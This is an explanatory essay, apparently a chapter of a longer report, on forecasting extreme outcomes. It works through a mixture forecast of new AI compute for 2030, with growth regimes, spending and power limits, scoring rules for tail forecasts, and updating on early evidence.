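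The disruptiveness of papers is a more controversial measure. Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), call a paper disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on. By this measure, average disruptiveness fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that much of the decline comes from faulty records. A paper whose reference list is missing from the database automatically looks highly disruptive, and such gaps are more common for older papers. Measures of scientific progress can therefore have the same problems with definitions as counts of papers.

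AI can also make individual researchers more successful while narrowing the range of topics they study collectively. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. The analysis covers decades of machine learning as a research tool, as well as recent writing assistants. Ambitious scientists may have been the first to adopt AI, so the threefold difference may not be due to AI alone.

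Knowledge can also increase sharply with almost no change in the number of papers. By 2022, biologists had spent several decades determining the structures of about 190,000 proteins by experiment. That year, Google DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million, which it had described in a handful of papers. The predictions vary in quality and are less reliable than experiments, but a forecaster who tracked publications would have missed a thousandfold increase in the number of available structures.

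### What limited the count

The number of research papers published worldwide has grown steadily for three centuries. With trend growth of about 4% a year, the number would have to grow by 85% every year to end up ten times above trend after four years, and nothing like that has happened since 1665. But every paper in that record took a person weeks or months to write, so a forecaster can learn very little from it about how the number of papers would grow once the number of researchers no longer limits it.

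The limit is already weakening. In 2024, Sakana AI described a system called The AI Scientist, which ran machine-learning experiments and wrote them up for about $15 per paper. At that price, 3.5 million manuscripts, as many as the world's yearly output of science and engineering articles, would cost about $53 million. Most would probably be poor, and the system worked only on experiments that a computer can run. But the cost of writing no longer rules out a tenfold increase in manuscripts.

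Forecasting the number of published articles is safer than forecasting the number of manuscripts, because editors and reviewers still limit how many articles appear. Suppose journals receive 100 manuscripts and publish 30. If submissions rise tenfold and the journals expand by half, they publish 45 of 1,000 manuscripts. Submissions rise by 1 OOM but publications rise by only 0.18 OOM, and the acceptance rate falls from 30% to 4.5%.

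The rules for which papers count can change too. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because it was receiving too many, many of them written with AI. A forecaster who had predicted the number of arXiv papers would then have to separate a change in research from a change in the rules. It helps to specify the database, the document types and the treatment of withdrawn papers when making the forecast, and to forecast the number of authors and the papers per author separately. If AI agents start submitting papers without a human author, papers per author stops being useful, and the historical growth rate loses most of its value as a prior.

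## Combining the methods: a forecast of AI compute for 2030

A mixture forecast is a weighted average of several probability distributions, one for each assumption about how growth will behave. The example below uses one to forecast new compute in 2030, starting from 2026, and to estimate the chance that it ends up a factor of ten above or below its trend. The weights, spreads and alternative growth rates are illustrative, and the forecast is easy to recalculate with different ones.

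### Three growth rates

If new compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow 39-fold in four years. The mixture adds a slow regime, with growth of 1.4-fold a year, and a fast regime, with growth of sixfold a year, as in 2023.

| Regime | Growth over four years | Gap to trend | AI spending needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 1.4-fold a year | 3.8-fold | −1.0 OOM | $0.8 trillion |
| Trend, 2.5-fold a year | 39-fold | 0 | $7.9 trillion |
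| Fast, sixfold a year | 1,296-fold | +1.5 OOM | $263 trillion |

The last column starts from $1 trillion of spending in 2026 and assumes that chip performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2023. In the slow regime, compute grows more slowly than that, so spending falls by about 6% a year.

### When the growth rate might change

Under the trend-age rule, T/(T + t), the chance of a break by 2030 is 57% if the trend began in 2023, 36% if it began in 2019 and 20% if it began in 2010. Weighting the three start dates equally gives 38%. The rule doesn't predict the direction of a break, so the 38% is split evenly between the slow and fast regimes.

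Each component also needs a spread. Ordinary noise of a sixth of an OOM a year adds up to a third of an OOM over four years, a factor of 2.2. After a break, the new growth rate is also uncertain, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1 OOM a year, so annual growth in the slow regime typically lies between 1.1-fold and 1.8-fold. If the break comes at the start, the two sources together give a standard deviation of 0.52 OOM in 2030.

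| Start of the new regime | Probability | Chance of ending ten times below trend, if slow | Chance of ending ten times above trend, if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 14.5% | 51% | 84% |
| Year 2 | 10.0% | 29% | 62% |
| Year 3 | 7.5% | 10% | 27% |
| Year 4 | 5.9% | 2% | 4% |
| No break | 62.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Weighting these chances by their probabilities gives a 5.6% chance of ending ten times below trend and a 10.4% chance of ending ten times above it. The 10.4% figure is far too high because the mixture does not yet account for the limits on building and paying for the chips.

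### What chips, power and money allow

Long construction times delay the start of a boom. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates two to three years for a very large power plant, about two years for a major upgrade of a chip factory and four to five years for a new one. The example therefore moves 90% of the fast regimes that would start in the first two years to year 3. Projects already under construction also protect against an early slump, but less reliably, so the example moves only half of the slow regimes that would start in those years to year 3. These changes lower the chance of ending ten times below trend to 3.7% and the chance of ending ten times above it to 5.1%.

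Money is a much harder limit on the upper side. Ten times the trend level would take about $79 trillion of spending in 2030, or two thirds of what the world produced in 2023. The total is still implausibly large if we count only the chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* lists about $60 billion of AI chip purchases in the last quarter of 2025. On trend, that becomes $3.2 trillion a year by late 2030, so ten times the trend level would cost $32 trillion a year.

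Supplying the electricity would be just as hard. Chips sold in 2025 needed roughly 13 gigawatts. If computing power per watt keeps improving by 43% a year, the chips sold in 2030 will need about 210 gigawatts on trend and 2,100 in a tenfold overshoot. In the overshoot, that one year's chips would use more than a third of the world's electricity, assuming the 2025 ratio of electricity use to chip capacity.

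These limits apply to total AI compute, and a single training run is less constrained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts and that developers can probably find about 10. It also cites an estimate that chip production could support a run 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, compared with 10,000 times on the current trend. So a tenfold overshoot is physically possible for one run, partly because a company can take a larger share of the world's chips, which doesn't increase the world total.

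The forecast should give a tenfold overshoot some probability, because the argument from money and power that rules it out may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the theory, model and arithmetic behind it are sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument fails, for example because chips become much cheaper or economic growth turns explosive. The chance of an overshoot is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5.1%, or about 0.5%.

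A forecaster who prefers a simulation can use a soft cap. In a forecasting model from 2023, Epoch AI replaces projected spending v with

l(1 − exp(−v/l))

where l is the most that anyone could spend. Spending far below the limit hardly changes, and spending far above it ends up just under the limit. With a limit of $10 trillion, the $7.9 trillion needed for the trend becomes $5.5 trillion, and the $79 trillion needed for the overshoot becomes almost exactly $10 trillion. The chance of a tenfold overshoot then depends on the chance that the limit itself is above $79 trillion. Epoch AI draws the limit at random in each run, which has much the same effect as the 10% allowance for a flawed argument.

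The probability removed by the soft cap should go to outcomes close to the trend, because a boom that runs out of money ends near the limit. Rescaling all the remaining outcomes instead would make a slump look more likely just because a boom is expensive.

### The result and what it depends on

With these choices, new compute has a 3.7% chance of ending up at least ten times below trend in 2030 and a 0.5% chance of ending up at least ten times above it. The chance of a shortfall of at least a factor of three is about 16%. The table changes one choice at a time:

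| Change | Ten times below | Ten times above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Trend began in 2023 | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Trend began in 2010 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 80% of breaks lead to the slow regime | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| 80% of breaks lead to the fast regime | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Slow regime raised to 50%, at the expense of the trend | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| Trend component centred a factor of two lower | 4.7% | 0.5% |
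| No limit from construction times | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| No limit from money and power | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| No limits at all | 5.6% | 10.4% |

The estimate for the lower tail ranges from 1.5% to 9.6%, so 3.7% is too precise, and "between 1 in 70 and 1 in 10" is a fairer summary. The estimate for the upper tail depends mostly on whether the argument from money and power is right.

Nearly all of the tail probability comes from the regimes. The slow regime has a weight of 19% and, on average, a 19% chance of leading to a tenfold shortfall, so it contributes 3.6 percentage points. The trend component has most of the weight but adds less than 0.1 percentage points. Refining the trend estimate, for example from 2.5-fold growth to 2.4-fold, would therefore change the tail probability very little, while doubling the slow regime's weight would nearly double it. This makes studying the possible causes of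 a slump more useful here than refining the trend.

### Counting the same uncertainty twice

A forecaster could use a single heavy-tailed distribution instead of separate regimes. If the stated standard deviation is a third of an OOM, a tenfold overshoot is three standard deviations out. A normal distribution gives this a 0.13% chance. Shlyakhter and Kammen's exponential tails give it about 5% with u = 1, their value for physical constants, and 16% with u = 3, their value for population and energy projections. The choice of tail can therefore change the probability by a factor of more than 100. The distributions are symmetric, so a tenfold shortfall is as likely as a tenfold overshoot.

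Using both methods at once is a mistake because it counts the same kind of surprise twice. Giving the mixture's trend component exponential tails instead of normal ones raises the chance of a tenfold shortfall from 3.7% to 6.7% with u = 1 and to 13.8% with u = 3. But the records behind u = 3 already include permanent changes in growth, such as energy projections that missed a change in the market, and the mixture's regimes represent the same kind of change. Forecasters who model breaks explicitly should therefore keep the tails of each component thin. If they can't say what the breaks might look like, they are better off with a single heavy-tailed distribution.

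The random-walk formula widens a forecast when the growth rate comes from a few years of data, and this widening partly overlaps with the slow and fast regimes. With three past yearly changes, the formula would raise the standard deviation of the trend component from 0.33 to 0.51 OOM, and the chance of a tenfold shortfall to about 5%. Part of the widening is justified, because the trend may really be 2.2-fold or 2.8-fold without any break. But the slow and fast regimes also cover the possibility that growth after 2026 differs from the past average.

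A forecaster can also count a limit twice, by making the slow regime more likely because money will run short and then thinning the upper tail for the same reason. To avoid this, the example splits breaks evenly before it applies the limits.

The problem gets worse when a forecaster averages other people's complete forecasts. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that a weighted average of distributions tends to be more spread out than its components. For example, if two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 0.4 OOM and their centres are 0.4 OOM apart, an equally weighted average of the two distributions has a standard deviation of 0.45 OOM. The extra width helps if both forecasts were too narrow, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this partly explains why averaging works so well in practice. But the average is too wide if both were well calibrated, meaning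 that outcomes fell in their ranges as often as stated. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) proposes a correction that weights parts of each distribution differently, but estimating those weights requires past forecasts, which are scarce for AI compute.

The three regimes alone don't have this problem, because the slow component only describes what happens if growth slows. The problem arises if someone adds a full forecast, such as a bank's, as a fourth component, because the bank has probably already allowed for a slowdown.

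### Setting the weights

Averaging growth rates instead of distributions loses the tails. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models will exceed regulators' compute thresholds. They had two estimates of how fast the compute used for AI grows, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. They gave the 3.4-fold estimate three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and combined the two into a single rate of 4.1-fold a year with a standard deviation of 0.5.

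Over four years, growth of 3.4-fold a year multiplies compute by 134, and growth of 6.3-fold a year multiplies it by 1,575. A mixture would keep both possibilities, with a 25% weight on the second. In the averaged version, 6.3 is more than four standard deviations from the centre, and growth that fast has a probability of less than 1 in 100,000. Kumar and Manning also publish results for other weightings, but each of those is still centred on a single rate.

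No formula produces the right weights, but translating each regime into concrete events makes them easier to debate. A lender or an energy planner probably has no useful opinion about the weight of a "slow regime", but may have one about whether investment will fall. For new compute to be ten times below trend in 2030, AI spending would have to be about $0.8 trillion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine large cloud companies will invest $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. If that is roughly right, a tenfold shortfall means that investment falls by almost half between 2027 and 2030.

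In the article on lead times, Epoch AI argues that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer, by about a year for each tenfold increase in scale. Investors also prefer to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. The argument is about single AI companies, but it can be applied to new compute as a whole. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.5 years, and with the delay it would take 3.5. Growth would slow to 1.9-fold a year, and new compute in 2030 would be below trend by a factor of 2.8. Longer lead times are therefore a good reason to expect a shortfall of a factor of two or three, but a tenfold shortfall would also require investors to pull back.

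Evidence since then has been mixed. The article forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to be larger than any of today's sites by January 2028. The two dates may refer to different phases of the project, but lead times don't seem to have grown as quickly as the argument implies.

The fast regime needs much stronger causes. AI would have to speed up the construction of factories and power plants, which it has barely begun to do, or raise economic output enough to pay for them. Faster software research isn't enough, because it doesn't build them. Someone who sees a 5% chance of AI doing either by 2030 should give the fast regime well under the 19% it has in the example. But they should also reduce the probability of its most extreme outcomes by less, because an economy growing that fast could afford more compute.

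### Extremes that come together

Compute, electricity and research output share many causes. A credit crunch would reduce chip orders and slow the growth of electricity use, and AI that can do research could raise all three. Multiplying three separate forecasts together can therefore be very misleading, even if each has sensible tails.

Suppose each of the three series has a 5% chance of an extreme shortfall. If they were independent, all three would fall short together once in 8,000 cases. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of an investment slump, and that each series has a 40% chance of an extreme shortfall in a slump and a 1.1% chance otherwise. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but all three now fall short together about once in 156 cases. If compute falls short, the chance that electricity does too is 32%, up from 5%.

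A forecaster can sample the regime first, then sample every series given that regime. Forecasting the series together also exposes forecasts that contradict each other. The IEA's central projection for 2030 implies that data centre electricity use rises by about 93 terawatt-hours a year. In 2025, it rose by 70 terawatt-hours while buyers acquired about 13 gigawatts of AI chips. At that ratio, the IEA's increase would support about 17 gigawatts of new chips a year, hardly more than in 2025. New compute could then grow only about 1.6-fold a year, much closer to the slow regime than to the trend. If new compute stayed on trend until 2030, data centres would use roughly 3,000 terawatt-hours that year, three times the IEA's figure.

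This conversion is rough, because computing power per watt could improve faster and owners will retire old chips. But the two forecasts would agree only if it were wrong by a factor of five, so a planner who uses 2.5-fold growth for compute and the IEA's central case for electricity is making inconsistent assumptions. Industry forecasts of 25 to 43 gigawatts for 2027 suggest that the IEA's figure is too low. Someone who trusts the IEA more should shift much of the trend's weight to slower growth, as in the sensitivity table's row that gives the slow regime 50%.

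Research output is less closely linked to compute, especially in a downturn. If chip sales collapsed, installed chips would keep running, and writing papers with AI takes little of their capacity. Research can also change quickly while compute stays on trend. According to Epoch AI, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. New compute grew at about its usual pace over the past year. A joint forecast should therefore tie compute closely to electricity and much more loosely to papers.

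### Testing a forecast of the tails

Judging forecasters only on extreme events can favor those who exaggerate. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 standard deviations to the same forecast. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the good forecaster. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. Choosing AI forecasters by whether they foresaw the surge of 2023 could likewise favor those who always forecast too high.

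A sound test needs a proper scoring rule, one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. One example is the logarithmic score, which Jones and colleagues used to compare growth models. It is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Suppose one forecast gives a tenfold miss a 5% chance and another gives it 0.5%. The second scores better by 0.046 each time no miss happens, but the first scores better by 2.3 when one does, which offsets the second's advantage from about 50 forecasts without a miss.

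Another option is to weight the score towards the tail. The continuous ranked probability score, which Kaack and colleagues used for the energy forecasts, has a threshold-weighted version that counts only values beyond a chosen point, such as those more than three times the trend. It remains proper because the threshold is fixed in advance and every forecast is scored, even for uneventful years. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses this score to compare an AI weather model with a conventional one on heavy rain.

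Weighting may not help much. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could distinguish a normal distribution from a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. For thresholds far out in the tail, the plain logarithmic score did much better than the weighted ones. In statistical theory, when one of the two distributions is true, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all the data, because ordinary outcomes also carry some information about which one is right. With real forecasts, neither distribution is exactly true, so the plain score's advantage is less certain.

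A forecast can score well even if its tails are wrong. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, point out that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail behaviour, and they prove that using several rules together doesn't solve this. They recommend directly checking how often outcomes pass a high threshold and how far beyond it they go. Suppose 200 forecasts each gave a 5% chance to a miss of more than a factor of three. About ten should miss by that much. If 25 do, the forecasts understate how often large misses occur. If ten do but six of them are off by more than a factor of 20, the forecasts have the frequency right but probably understate how large the misses are.

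None of this works with a single series, because it takes an average of between 40 and 90 independent cases for the evidence to favour the better of the 5% and 0.5% forecasts by 20 to 1. Collecting that many four-year forecasts of new compute would take at least 160 years. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples, even with suitable scores.

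The alternative is to pool many series, such as sales of different technologies, and test the same forecasting method on all of them. Shared shocks make the pool less informative. Fifty series whose results have a pairwise correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as eight independent ones. A pool that spans several decades and unrelated industries is therefore better than a larger one of AI companies in the same boom. Pooling tests the method, but not the particular weights chosen for AI compute.

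### Updating on early signs

A forecaster can revise the mixture each year before 2030, giving more weight to the regimes under which that year's growth was more likely. The size of the revision depends on how much more likely the growth was under one regime than under another.

If new compute grew 1.8-fold in 2027 instead of 2.5-fold, that would be only weak evidence of a slowdown. With ordinary noise of a sixth of an order of magnitude, 1.8-fold growth is almost as likely on trend as in the slow regime. After the adjustment for construction times, the slow regime had a 3.6% chance of starting in 2027, and this result would raise it to 3.8%. Growth of 1.4-fold is 2.7 times as likely in the slow regime as on trend, and would raise the chance to 9%. A second year of 1.4-fold growth would raise it to about 22%.

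So even after two very bad years, the slow regime is still less likely than not, because its initial probability was so low. The forecast for 2030 should still fall by much more than these probabilities suggest. After two years of 1.4-fold growth, new compute is already 3.2 times below its old trend, and a random walk has no tendency to return to that trend. The forecaster therefore lowers the level at once but the expected growth rate only gradually.

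Quarterly figures take even more patience to interpret, because a lull between chip generations can look like a slowdown. The latest data from Epoch AI may show such a lull. It is better to compare the same stage of two chip generations than neighbouring quarters.

Evidence of a cause can justify a larger revision than the series itself. Suppose lenders stopped financing data centres, and this were five times as likely in the slow regime as on trend. The chance of being in the slow regime, 9% after one bad year, would then rise to 33%. This calculation treats the bad year and the loss of financing as independent evidence. If sales were weak because lenders had already pulled back, the chance should rise by less. In late 2026, investment plans did not suggest a slowdown. TrendForce had raised its forecast for the growth of cloud investment in 2027 from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper.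 With chips improving by 49% a year, that would let new compute grow about 2.4-fold, almost exactly on trend.

Early signs of a fast regime are harder to interpret. Epoch AI finds that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, which would be a 4,096-fold increase if it lasted a year. Growth that fast can't last long, and it started from a low level. The trend is evidence that AI is taking over research work, which is one of the causes a fast regime would need. Orders for chip-making equipment and power plants would be much stronger evidence about compute in 2030, because the extra compute can't exist by then without them.
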